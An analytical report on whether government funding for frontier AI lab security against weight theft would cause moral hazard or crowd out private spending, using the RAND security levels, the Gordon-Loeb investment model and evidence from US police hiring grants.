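# Moral hazard and crowding out when governments pay for AI lab security

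## What governments are being asked to pay for, and who pays now

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Foreign intelligence services want what these companies have, and keeping out the best of them probably costs more than a company will spend on its own. Several researchers and policy groups have therefore proposed that governments pay part of the cost. Economists have two standard worries about such arrangements. Moral hazard means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the cost. Crowding out means that private spending falls because public money pays for the same thing.

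### What there is to protect

The most valuable thing to steal is a set of model weights, the numbers a trained model consists of. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the research and computing that went into it, and can remove its safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish (2024) described in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* how his research group spent a few hundred dollars to strip the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published.

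A lab also holds research secrets (training methods, code, data) that would help a rival build a comparable model without stealing one. Attackers can get in through its staff. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites North Korean operatives who got remote IT jobs in the United States under stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Attackers can also break into or sabotage the data centers that house the machines storing the weights.

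RAND, an American research institute, set out a scale for all this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each describes the attacker a lab can withstand. In Ladish's plain-language version they run roughly as follows:

- SL1 is the basic protection most companies have against random attacks by individuals.
- SL2 stops most opportunistic crime, such as ransomware and mass phishing.
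- SL3 holds against well-resourced groups that are not states. Ladish's example is Lapsus$, a gang that got into Nvidia by tricking people and left with source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords.
- SL4 holds against the less capable states, and against a top state that has other priorities (the lab is number 400 on its list, say).
- SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

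The difference between SL4 and SL5 therefore depends partly on the attacker's priorities. A lab at SL4 can become inadequately protected as its models become more worth stealing, even if its security stays the same.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab can reach SL3 with private money in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. They think SL5 takes at least five years and needs active support from national security agencies. They show no calculation behind these figures, which are best read as expert judgment. The estimate for SL5 has not shrunk much since February 2024, when Ladish relayed a RAND estimate that the necessary research might take as long as five years.

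The SL5 Task Force brings together about 50 people from labs, data center operators, chip suppliers and government to write a technical standard and a roadmap, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. By 2028 or 2029, it wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Its first standard concentrates on the requirements with the longest lead times, because labs can't retrofit buildings or change hardware orders at short notice.

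Outsiders can only guess how secure the labs are today. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that they were between SL2 and SL3. In their May 2026 policy memo, *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino still judged most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal attackers. Gekker and colleagues' estimate implies that SL3 was about a year's work away in July 2026, which would mean that at least some labs had not reached it.

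### Why labs might stop short of SL5

Labs have good commercial reasons to guard weights that cost billions of dollars to produce. The case for public money depends on the claim that these reasons are not strong enough to get labs all the way to SL5. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, gives two arguments for that claim in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress).

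A lab bears only a fraction of the harm when its security fails. If a foreign state plants a back door in a model for use in some future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. The harm that the lab bears is the private loss, and the harm that falls on everyone else is the external loss. As an invented example, suppose a theft would cause a private loss of $4 billion and an external loss of $36 billion, and a security measure costing $500 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 5 percent. The measure would save the lab an expected $200 million a year, so the lab has no commercial reason to buy it. But the expected saving for the lab and everyone else combined would be $2 billion a year, which is more than the measure costs. A subsidy of a little over $300 million a year would make the measure worth buying for the lab.

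Gekker and colleagues add that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, and that the benefits of the later layers go mostly to society. That would explain why private funding might get a lab to SL4 but no further.

Nevo's other reason is competition, since a lab that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* and cite former lab employees who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow down.

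These two grounds support different remedies. If competition were the only problem, a rule binding every lab would fix it at little public cost, because no lab would lose ground to another by complying. Foreign labs would still be outside the rule, which is one reason Mitch and colleagues give for caution about strict mandates. External losses are a reason for governments to pay, but equally a reason to regulate.

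Mitch and colleagues also report the argument that labs need no help, because frontier developers have reputations and intellectual property to protect and plenty of money and expertise to do it with. This seems about right for SL3 and SL4, and it fits the estimate that private money can reach those levels. The argument is weaker for SL5, which requires some things that labs can't buy. Gekker and colleagues list counterintelligence support against state infiltration and air-gapped facilities (ones with no connection to outside networks) at secure sites, and argue that only a government has the authority to provide these at scale.

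### Four kinds of support

Gekker and colleagues sort public-private partnerships by what the partners do together: build infrastructure, share knowledge, do research, regulate, or finance. To understand how a lab will respond to public support, it is more useful to sort that support by how it changes the lab's incentives, which gives four kinds.

Cash and tax credits lower the price of security but leave the buying to the lab. A 25 percent credit, for instance, would leave a lab paying 75 cents of each dollar it spent. This category includes what Gekker and colleagues call financial partnerships, meaning direct funding or subsidies to offset the cost of advanced measures. They also mention tax incentives, and government purchasing commitments for labs that reach a verified security level. The purchasing commitments pay for a result, while the other measures pay for an expense. The obvious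 weakness of cash is that it can free up a lab's own money for something else.

In-kind help is security that government supplies directly. Nevo wants the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems in live exercises every quarter, using physical intrusion, social engineering and software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Labs would then have to fix critical findings quickly. Rosen and Covino ask the NSA to extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers, for voluntary threat detection. Ladish explains that a state has to do the attack testing because private testers cannot legally plant spies in a company or compromise its suppliers, both of which real attackers do. A lab cannot divert in-kind help to buying chips. It could still lay off its own testers, but it could never buy much of what an intelligence agency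 offers, so there is less private spending to displace.

Government-owned secure facilities are the most expensive item. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small prototypes that run finished models but don't train new ones, and then full-scale SL5 data centers, whose construction the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead. The cost would be tens of billions of dollars. Government would own the sites, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo doesn't separate the cost of protection from the ordinary cost of a data center, so it is hard to tell how much of the money would be a security subsidy. The government, as owner, would also set the level of physical security at these sites instead of the lab.

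Covering a lab's losses reduces what a breach costs the lab but doesn't change the price of protection. Insurance, liability caps and promises to compensate victims all do this. So does a backstop, which is a government promise to cover losses above some level. A backstop can be unwritten, as when a lab expects Washington to rescue it because it has become too important to fail. Nevo doesn't ask for a backstop, and none of the partnership proposals in *AI Security Priorities* includes one. The closest proposal is a suggestion by Gekker and colleagues to clarify liability or safe-harbor rules, meaning legal protection for a lab that has verifiably followed best practice. The lab would at least have to take precautions to qualify for that protection.

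### Who pays now

AI labs now pay for almost all of their own security. They don't publish their security budgets, so the evidence on their spending is thin and partly old. Ladish, who was one of two part-time security staff at Anthropic in 2022, said that by February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double soon. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, which would be $10 billion for a lab that spends $30 billion a year. Ladish warned that the estimate was not well calibrated. It may also be out of date, because most of the growth in lab budgets since then has gone into computing, and security costs don't necessarily rise in step with the number of chips.

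The US government contributes mainly expertise. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in national security work. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* sets out who got which task:

- The NSA's AI Security Center is to build partnerships with willing companies. The work could include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, security research that companies couldn't undertake alone, and hardening data centers.
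- The Department of Energy is to commission new high-security computing facilities, as part of a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power.
- The White House budget office is to review whether existing federal grants can go toward finding software vulnerabilities with AI.

By December 2026 the NSA was saying openly that it works with the labs against foreign spying (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The companies wanted this kind of help. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, notes their calls for easier engagement with national security agencies.

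None of these tasks is a grant or a tax credit for a lab's own security. The energy department's new facilities come closest to what Nevo proposed, but they serve the government's needs, and a lab could not count on moving its commercial work into them. As of December 2026, the United States has no large public subsidy for lab security, at least none that the government has made public, so nobody has observed how a frontier lab responds to one. Evidence has to come from other industries where governments pay for protection or cover losses, and it applies to AI labs only by analogy.

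In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with the cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead. The designation would open up federal resources for security, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). It is unclear how much CISA could help, since the agency had lost about a third of its staff over the preceding year, according to Horizon.

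### The three fears

Moral hazard occurs when a cyclist stops carrying a heavy lock because insurance would fully replace a stolen bicycle. Crowding out occurs when public spending replaces private spending. Suppose the residents of a private lane together pay $600 a winter to have the snow cleared. The town starts clearing it too, at a cost of $1,000, and the residents cancel their contractor. The residents haven't become reckless, and the lane is clearer than before, but $600 of the town's money replaces what they were already spending and only $400 goes to extra clearing.

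The fear that labs will cut their own security spending is the snow-clearing problem. In the earlier example, the lab's private loss was $4 billion, too little for it to buy the $500 million measure without help, so the subsidy added security. Had its private loss been $12 billion, the measure would have saved it $600 million a year, and it would have paid the full cost itself. A $300 million subsidy would then only have freed that much of the lab's money for other uses. A government that can't see a lab's private loss can't easily tell whether its subsidy is adding security.

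Government involvement could also let a lab shift the blame for a breach. If thieves steal the weights from a government-owned site, or from a lab that recently passed an NSA exercise, the lab can tell its customers, the courts and Congress that the state was responsible. A lab that expects this defense to work expects to lose less from a breach, so it has less reason to prevent one, even though nobody has sold it insurance.

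The last fear is that government funding will make labs race harder. Total risk depends on care (how well a lab guards each model) and on activity (how many powerful models it develops, and how soon). Strong security is expensive and gets in researchers' way, so it currently slows development slightly. If governments cover the cost, a lab may develop models faster. If it halves the chance of theft for each model but develops three times as many, the expected number of thefts goes up.

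The main funding proposals hardly discuss the three fears. Nevo's IFP essay doesn't mention moral hazard, crowding out or blame. It addresses the opposite worry about speed, saying that having SL5 tools available does not by itself slow AI progress. Rosen and Covino don't raise the three fears either. Mitch and colleagues open by warning that overly strict rules could hold back innovation, shut out small firms and give China an advantage. Ladish does worry about government involvement, but the concern is that the state could gain monopoly control of a very powerful technology.

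In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". They may well be right about the stakes, but a breached lab could use that argument to defend itself.

Gekker and colleagues come closest to discussing moral hazard and crowding out, but they focus on the opposite risk. In the partnership proposals, they say they are concerned that companies might bear "disproportionate costs" for measures that mostly protect the nation. They don't consider that companies might use public money to pay less than they do now. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to labs and governments. They disclose that it could profit from the recommendations, and RAND had the paper independently reviewed for that reason.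 Some of their conditions would still help. They want clear lines of accountability, with independent audits and defined decision rights over standards and funding, which would make it harder to dispute afterwards who was in charge. They would also tie purchasing commitments to verified security levels, so a lab that cut its own spending and became less secure as a result would lose the contract.

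## Why a lab may cut its own security spending when public money arrives

When a lab receives public money for security, how much of its own money it keeps spending depends on how much security it already wanted and on whether the public money makes the lab's next dollar more or less useful. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and other researchers have extended it many times.

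### How much security a lab buys for itself

Three numbers describe the company. Its vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing beyond the basic protection it already has. L is what a successful attack would cost the company. (Gordon and Loeb multiply that cost by the chance that anyone attacks at all. For a frontier lab it is simplest to assume that somebody will.) The last number, a, measures how much protection a dollar buys. If the company spends z million dollars, the chance of a breach falls to

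v / (1 + az)

Spending 1/a million dollars halves the risk. Halving it again takes another 2/a million dollars, and no amount of spending brings it to zero.

The company wants the smallest possible sum of security spending and expected loss:

z + vL / (1 + az)

One more million dollars of security costs a million and reduces the expected loss by avL / (1 + az)² million. The company should keep spending until that saving has shrunk to exactly what it pays, which happens when

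1 + az = √(avL)

The chance of a breach is then v / √(avL). The product avL is the amount that the first dollar of security saves the company. If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending, and the company spends nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has v = 0.5, a = 0.02 and L = $10 billion. An attack then has an even chance of success against the basic protection, and $50 million of extra security halves that chance. With L in millions of dollars, avL is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100, and its square root is 10. The lab spends $450 million, and the chance of a breach falls to 5 percent.

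Suppose that a breach would cause $90 billion of total harm, including the lab's own loss. With 90,000 in the same formula, the square root is 30, so the best level of spending for society is $1,450 million, which leaves a 1.7 percent chance of a breach. Raising spending from $450 million to that level would cut the expected harm by $3,000 million. The lab would get only a ninth of that saving, about $333 million, which is less than the extra $1,000 million it would spend, so it stops at $450 million.

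Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) calculated an upper limit on such a gap in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. In their extension of the model, external losses never justify extra spending of more than 37 percent of the expected external loss. For this lab the limit would be about $15 billion, so a gap of $1 billion is fairly modest.

### Public security that replaces the lab's own

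Suppose the government pays, without conditions, for $300 million of the same security that the lab buys for itself, such as guards and network monitoring. The chance of a breach depends only on total spending. The lab still wants a total of $450 million, because any dollar beyond that saves it less than a dollar. It therefore cuts its own spending to $150 million. The chance of a breach stays at 5 percent, and the government's $300 million in effect goes to the lab's shareholders.

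Larger contributions work out as follows:

| Public security ($m) | Lab's own spending ($m) | Total ($m) | Chance of a breach | Share of public money that adds security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 450 | 5.0% | – |
| 300 | 150 | 450 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 450 | 0 | 450 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 55% |
| 1,450 | 0 | 1,450 | 1.7% | 69% |

Suppose a lab spends $450 million on security and the government pays $1,000 million to bring the total to $1,450 million. The lab then withdraws its own $450 million, leaving the total at $1,000 million. To reach $1,450 million, the government has to pay the full amount.

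Crowding out is limited, though, because a lab can't cut more than it was spending. Small programs therefore lose the largest share to it. A program of up to $450 million adds no security, while 69 percent of the largest program in the table is additional spending. If SL5 costs anything like the $10 billion a year that Ladish's rough guess implied, and labs now spend a few hundred million, displacement would waste only a small part of the money.

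The result also depends on the money being unconditional. The subsidy for the $500 million measure in the earlier example added security because the lab could get it only by buying a measure it would not otherwise have bought. A matching subsidy differs from both, because it lowers what the lab pays for each additional dollar of security.

A public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, such as a levee. Warr showed in 1983 that moving income between people who contribute to a public good does not change the total they provide, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved a more general version in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Say that Ann gives $60 toward a levee and Bob gives $40. If the government takes $10 from Ann and hands it to Bob, they each give $50. Both can afford exactly what they could before, and the levee is no higher. If the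 government instead taxes each of them $10 and spends the $20 on the levee, each gives $10 less, so the total is still $100. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain that people find it best to change their behavior in ways that undo what the government did.

They also explain that the result holds only if the money moves among people who already contribute and none of them stops contributing as a result. Public money therefore seems likely to raise total spending on lab security, because most of it would come from taxpayers who contribute nothing to it now. If the government taxes a third neighbor who never gave anything and spends the money on the levee, Ann and Bob are in effect richer. They spend part of the windfall on the levee and the rest on themselves, so total spending on the levee rises, but by less than the government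 spent.

Unlike Ann and Bob, a company that maximizes profit stops buying security when the next dollar spent would save it less than a dollar, however rich it is. So each public dollar crowds out a dollar of the lab's own spending, wherever the tax money comes from, until the lab spends nothing of its own.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyzed the case where a computer system's security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort, and the rest free ride. Here that party is the government, which cares about $90 billion of harm while the lab cares about $10 billion.

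The government is unlikely to avoid this by announcing that it will pay nothing, because the lab has little reason to believe the announcement. If the government did pay nothing, the lab would spend its $450 million and the country would face an expected harm of $4.5 billion. If the government paid the full $1,450 million, its spending and the expected harm would total $2.95 billion. The lab can do the same calculation and see that the government is better off paying.

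### Help that makes the lab's own spending work better

Against a top state attacker, ordinary security spending does much less. Keep v and L as they were, but let a be 0.0001, so that halving the risk would cost $10 billion. Now avL is 0.5. The first dollar saves the lab 50 cents, so the lab spends nothing against this attacker and the chance of a breach stays at 50 percent. (It would still protect itself against everybody else.)

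Cash is not good value here, even though there is no private spending for it to crowd out. If the government spent $1,250 million on more of the same security, the chance of a breach would fall only to 44 percent.

Suppose instead that government help makes each dollar of the lab's spending eight times as effective, which raises a to 0.0008. Then avL is 4 and its square root is 2. The lab now spends $1,250 million of its own money, and the chance of a breach falls from 50 to 25 percent. This is crowding in. How much of it happens depends on how far the help raises a:

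| a | Cost of halving the risk ($m) | What the first dollar saves the lab | Lab's own spending ($m) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | $0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.0002 | 5,000 | $1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.0004 | 2,500 | $2 | 1,036 | 35% |
| 0.0008 | 1,250 | $4 | 1,250 | 25% |
| 0.0032 | 313 | $16 | 938 | 12.5% |

If help only doubles the effectiveness of spending, the lab still spends nothing, because the first dollar still isn't worth more than it costs. As effectiveness increases further, the lab's spending rises quickly, peaks when avL is 4, and then falls. Gordon and Loeb derived the same peak, at which a company with this breach curve spends a quarter of the loss it would expect without extra security. So when avL starts below 4, help makes the lab spend more if it is large enough to matter but doesn't push avL far past 4. When avL is already above 4, any increase in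 effectiveness makes the lab spend less.

The turning point comes when avL is 4, where the lab's own spending has cut the chance of a breach exactly in half. A lab that has only slightly reduced the risk from some attacker will tend to respond to better tools by spending more, while a lab that has already removed most of that risk will spend less.

This kind of spending cut is much less worrying than ordinary crowding out. In the earlier example of the weaker attacker, where avL was 100, the lab spent $450 million. If government help doubles the effectiveness of that spending, the lab cuts it to about $329 million, but the chance of a breach still falls from 5 to 3.5 percent. The lab takes part of the benefit as savings and part as security. When public security simply replaces the lab's own, the lab takes the whole benefit as savings until it has nothing left to cut. An auditor who looked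 only at the lab's budget would see a cut in both cases.

Even with crowding in, labs spend less than society would want, because better tools make each dollar of security more effective but don't make the lab care about other people's losses. With a at 0.0008 and $90 billion of harm, the formula gives an 8 percent chance of a breach and spending of $6,250 million. The lab spends a fifth of that amount.

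### Which kinds of help do which

Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Unconditional grants for things labs already buy are substitutes for a lab's own spending. So are government guards, routine network monitoring and ordinary penetration tests (attacks a company commissions on its own systems).

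Classified threat intelligence mostly complements a lab's own security spending. A lab that knows which suppliers a foreign intelligence service has compromised can spend the same budget where it is most needed. The industry, government and civil society leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information sharing second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Research on equipment that nobody sells yet, such as the tamper-resistant hardware module for storing model weights on their list, also complements a lab's spending. A lab can't cut its spending on a product that doesn't exist, and once the product is available, the lab has something worth buying.

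Government help with vetting staff works differently, through what Varian calls the weakest link, where security depends on the weakest defense rather than on total effort. If a spy on the staff can copy the weights, better protection against hackers is worth little, and the lab has no reason to pay for it. Once the government has helped deal with the spies, that protection becomes worth buying. In Varian's model, each party matches the other's effort only up to the level it would want for its own sake, so the lab's private loss still limits how much it spends.

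Government red-teaming can raise or lower a lab's own security spending. The testers' findings probably matter more than whether the lab lays off its own testers. Suppose the lab in the first example had believed that v was 0.125 when it was really 0.5. It would have been spending $200 million, and learning the true value would raise that to $450 million. But a lab that learns it was safer than it thought has a reason to cut its spending.

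A government-owned secure site replaces the walls and guards that a lab would otherwise have paid for. It may also block a route of attack that had made the lab's other precautions pointless, which would give the lab more reason to spend on them. I expect the first effect to be larger for a lab that was about to build a well-protected data center anyway.

Gekker and colleagues also want public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. If companies cannot justify these measures, labs are spending nothing on them, and public money does not displace any private spending. But a lab has an incentive to describe a measure this way whether or not it is true.

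### What protecting one lab does to the others

Labs also affect each other's security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes this kind of dependence using the example of airlines that exchange luggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag from another airline.

Their numerical example has two airlines. A bombing would cost an airline $1,000, and screening costs $95. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10 percent chance of checking in a bomb itself. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 20 percent chance that a bomb arrives from it. When the other airline screens, an airline saves an expected $100 by screening too, so it pays the $95. When the other airline doesn't screen, the expected saving is only $80, because the airline may lose its plane to the other's bomb anyway. So either both airlines screen, at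 $95 each, or neither does and each expects to lose $280.

In this situation, a small subsidy to one airline can get both to screen. If neither airline is screening and the government offers one of them a little over $15, that airline will screen whatever the other does. The other then finds screening worthwhile without a subsidy. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, and Brookings' *Interdependent Security* describes how one company in a strategic position may get all the others to follow.

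AI labs resemble the airlines in some ways. They share suppliers and contractors, and employees move between them. A lab's secrets are also worth less if a thief can get similar ones from a careless rival. Protecting one lab would then make the others' precautions more valuable, so public money for one lab could lead the rest to spend more of their own money on security.

I doubt that this effect is large for frontier labs.

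The labs run largely separate networks, so a break-in at one spreads to another less easily than an unscreened bag transfers between airlines. In the airline example, one airline's decision to screen bags can lead the other to do the same only when screening costs between $80 and $100, and that range shrinks as the chance of contamination falls. Costs also differ between labs. An airline whose screening cost more than $100 would not follow the other's lead, and a small lab with expensive security needs might not either.

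Attackers can also change targets. If the government hardens one lab, a foreign intelligence service may turn to another. The second lab would then spend more on security, but part of the increase would only offset the risk that the subsidy had moved there. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to cover diverted attacks of this kind.

Shared defenses, by contrast, can weaken a lab's incentive to protect itself. Kunreuther and Heal cite work by Orszag and Stiglitz on fire departments, in which more public protection tends to reduce what homeowners do for themselves. Similarly, if a government service watched for intrusions at every lab, each lab could rely on it and do less.

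### A model of AI companies' safety spending

Crowding out also appears in a model designed for AI companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers but the developer bears no direct loss. The developer and the agencies can all pay for extra safety training, and the accident curve has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's.

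Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little in safety even to maximize the industry's combined profits. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, but the developer gains only through the access fees it negotiates, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the agencies. As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't because fees are negotiated separately.

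When the developer does more on safety, the agencies cut their own safety spending. The total never falls as a result, but it doesn't rise until the agencies have stopped spending altogether. While the agencies are still spending, a subsidy to them raises the total, but a subsidy to the developer only shifts work from them to the developer. Once the agencies have stopped, a subsidy to the developer does raise the total. Something similar could happen between a lab and the cloud company that hosts its models if the government paid the cloud company for protection the lab was already buying.

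Tsoy also compares subsidies with minimum standards and fines. Subsidies raise safety and profits but need public money, some of which the government could recover by taxing the companies that benefit. Standards and fines don't need public money, but they reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice but excludes catastrophic risks, and the spending in it is on training data rather than on preventing theft. Developers probably underinvest more in protecting weights from theft, because most of the people whom stolen weights might harm are not customers, whereas the agencies pay the developer at least something for a safer chatbot.

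### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured *a* for a frontier lab, and Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities in their model, so a lab could badly misjudge its risk. If a lab spends $450 million believing that *a* is 0.02, it thinks it has a 5 percent chance of a breach, but against an attacker for whom *a* is 0.0001, the chance is 48 percent. Telling the lab the true value might not help, because a profit-maximizing lab should respond by no longer spending against that attacker, so the information needs to come with something that makes defense cheaper.

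Some of these results hold even if the exact curve is unknown. Dollar-for-dollar crowding out follows from any smooth curve with diminishing returns, provided that public and private dollars buy the same protection. The turning point at avL = 4 is specific to one curve, but the rule of thumb behind it applies more widely. Across the whole family of curves from which Gordon and Loeb's formula comes, the lab's spending peaks when it has cut the risk to between 37 and 50 percent of its starting level.

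They also studied a second family, in which very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, spending is worthwhile only when v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. A company whose information is more vulnerable than that gives up on protecting it, much as the lab does against a top state.

The smoothness assumption is more doubtful for SL5. A lab can't buy a third of an air-gapped building, so a grant that falls short of the full price may buy nothing. Cutting an existing building by a third when public money arrives is equally hard. Gordon and Loeb defend smooth curves partly because companies can fire security staff and sell equipment. This suggests that crowding out would affect salaries and services first.

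Their model also leaves out how attackers respond. Varian describes a contest in which the attacker gives up if defense is cheap enough relative to what each side has at stake, and the defender then spends just enough to keep the attacker away. If public help made defense that cheap for a lab, the lab might spend much less and be safer.

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume a company that cares only about average outcomes, but a company facing ruin would probably spend more than their formula implies. The model is still useful for seeing which way incentives push, but its dollar figures for an AI lab deserve little weight.

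Labs may not maximize profit, either. Some of their leaders say they worry about the harm their models could do to the world. A lab that gave some weight to other people's losses would spend more on security, but it would still cut its own spending when public money arrived. Suppose it acted as if a breach would cost it $30 billion instead of $10 billion. Without public money, it would spend about $816 million. If the government contributed $300 million, the lab would cut its own spending by $300 million, because the total would still be the amount it wanted.

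A lab would not cut its own security spending in response to public money if it cared about its own contribution and not just the total. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, showed that untenable conclusions follow from assuming that people care only about how their contributions affect the total, and called for a fresh look at why people give. For example, a lab might want to show customers that it takes security seriously, or might have promised them a certain security team in a contract.

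A shortage of cash also weakens crowding out. If the lab in the first example wanted to spend $450 million but could find only $200 million, a public contribution of $300 million would lead it to cut just $50 million of its own spending. The other $250 million would be additional security spending. A lab may be in a similar position if its security chief keeps losing budget disputes over chip purchases. Gordon and Loeb say they did not model such conflicts inside a company.

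A lab's incentive to cut its own security spending would matter less if the government could observe that spending. Even if labs opened their books, much of it would be hard to separate from ordinary engineering. Growing budgets make cuts even harder to detect. Suppose a lab spent $450 million of its own money last year and had planned to spend $750 million this year. If it receives $300 million from the government and spends $450 million of its own money again, its books show no cut, but the public money has displaced $300 million of private money.

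Private information can change the amount of crowding out as well as hide it. Barbieri and Malueg studied contributors who know things about their own situation that others don't. They found that a dollar of public money can then displace less than a dollar of private contributions, exactly a dollar, or more than a dollar. In the last case, total spending would fall.

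## Evidence from subsidized policing, airport screening and research

Theory leaves open how much private money a public dollar displaces. The best measurements come from American policing, where the federal government has paid cities to hire officers since the 1990s. Officers are easy to count, and thousands of cities have applied for the money, so researchers can compare cities that got it with cities that didn't.

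### How many officers a grant adds

The Justice Department's Office of Community Oriented Policing Services runs the program, known as COPS. It grew out of a 1994 crime law, and its stated goal was to put 100,000 new officers on the street. In the 1990s, a hiring grant covered up to 75 percent of a new officer's cost for three years. The risk was that a city would use the money for officers it already planned to hire.

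Evans and Owens (2007), in *COPS and crime*, followed 2,074 cities of more than 10,000 people from 1990 to 2001. They found that police forces grew by 0.70 officers for each officer COPS grants had recently paid for. On average, then, cities would have employed three of every ten funded officers without the grants.

COPS didn't hand out grants at random, and grant sizes tended to vary with local crime. If the cities that got the most had already been expanding their forces, the estimated effect of the grants would include growth that would have happened without them. Evans and Owens checked for this and found no link between the size of a city's grants and its earlier trends in crime or police numbers. Mello (2018), in *More COPS, Less Crime*, still objects that such studies lack a clear control group and that officials may have sent money where they expected it to work best.

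Mello used a better natural experiment. The 2009 stimulus law raised the hiring program's budget from under $20 million a year to $1 billion. The COPS Office scored every application and funded the highest-scoring ones first until the money ran out, with different cutoffs for some states and for large cities. Mello compared 791 cities above their cutoff with about 3,500 below it. Police numbers in the two groups had moved together before 2009. Afterwards, they rose 3.2 percent in the cities above the cutoff relative to those below it, or 0.72 officers per 10,000 residents.

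The average grant paid for 1.7 officers per 10,000 residents, which implies a gain of about 0.43 officers for each one funded. This probably understates the gain while the grants lasted, because it averages over 2009 to 2014 and the grants ran for three years. In 2010 the gain was nearly one officer per 10,000 residents, or a little under 0.6 per funded officer. Cities that did not win a grant in 2009 could also win one in a later round, which would shrink the measured difference.

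*Assessing the COPS Office*, by Scheider, Spence and Hamilton, summarizes a larger study that Mello did for that office in 2024. The study covers 10,410 police agencies and grants from 2009 to 2016, and its main estimates are lower still.

| Estimate | Grants studied | Officers added per officer funded |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and Owens | 1990s | 0.70 |
| Weisburst, cited by Mello | 1994–2014 | 0.65 |
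| Implied by Mello's 2018 figures | 2009 | about 0.43 (just under 0.6 in 2010) |
| Mello's 2024 study, in Scheider and colleagues | 2009–2016 | 0.30–0.45 (about 0.60 in more flexible models) |

These estimates are all far below the program's official count. By the summer of 2000, the Attorney General was reporting that the program had funded more than 105,000 officers. GAO's *Community Policing Grants* (2005), an evaluation by Congress's audit agency, estimated that the grants had added about 17,000 officers in 2000, or 3 percent of the national total. Displacement explains only part of the gap, because the official count also included tens of thousands of existing officers whose time new computers and civilian staff were supposed to free for work on the street.

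GAO estimated that there were 17,000 more officers than there would have been without the grants, so its figure already accounts for displacement. A Brookings article took the 17,000 to be the number of officers funded and multiplied it by the 0.7 from Evans and Owens to get 11,900 extra officers, which subtracts displacement twice.

The number of officers added per officer funded also differs from the amount of extra policing per federal dollar, because under the original terms a city paid at least a quarter of the cost. Suppose an officer costs $60,000 a year and a city gets a grant for ten. The federal government pays $450,000, and the city is supposed to add $150,000. If the force grows by only seven officers, total police spending rises by $420,000. The city has then added none of the $150,000 and cut its own previous spending by $30,000, so about 93 percent of the federal money has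 paid for extra policing.

The 2009 grants covered all of a new officer's entry-level pay and benefits. With no city share, a gain of 0.43 officers for each one funded means that only about 43 percent of the money bought extra policing. (Both calculations assume that every officer costs the same. A city that lets veterans retire and replaces them with federally funded recruits saves more than they suggest.) So the difference between the 1990s and 2009 may be larger in dollars than in officers, although it is hard to know how much is due to the missing city share and how much to the recession.

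Even the low estimates show more growth in police forces than the Gordon-Loeb model of a profit-maximizing lab would predict. The average 2009 grant paid for only about 6 percent of a winning city's force, so a city that behaved like that lab would not have expanded its force at all. Economists call this departure from theory the flypaper effect, because the grant money sticks to the purpose it was given for.

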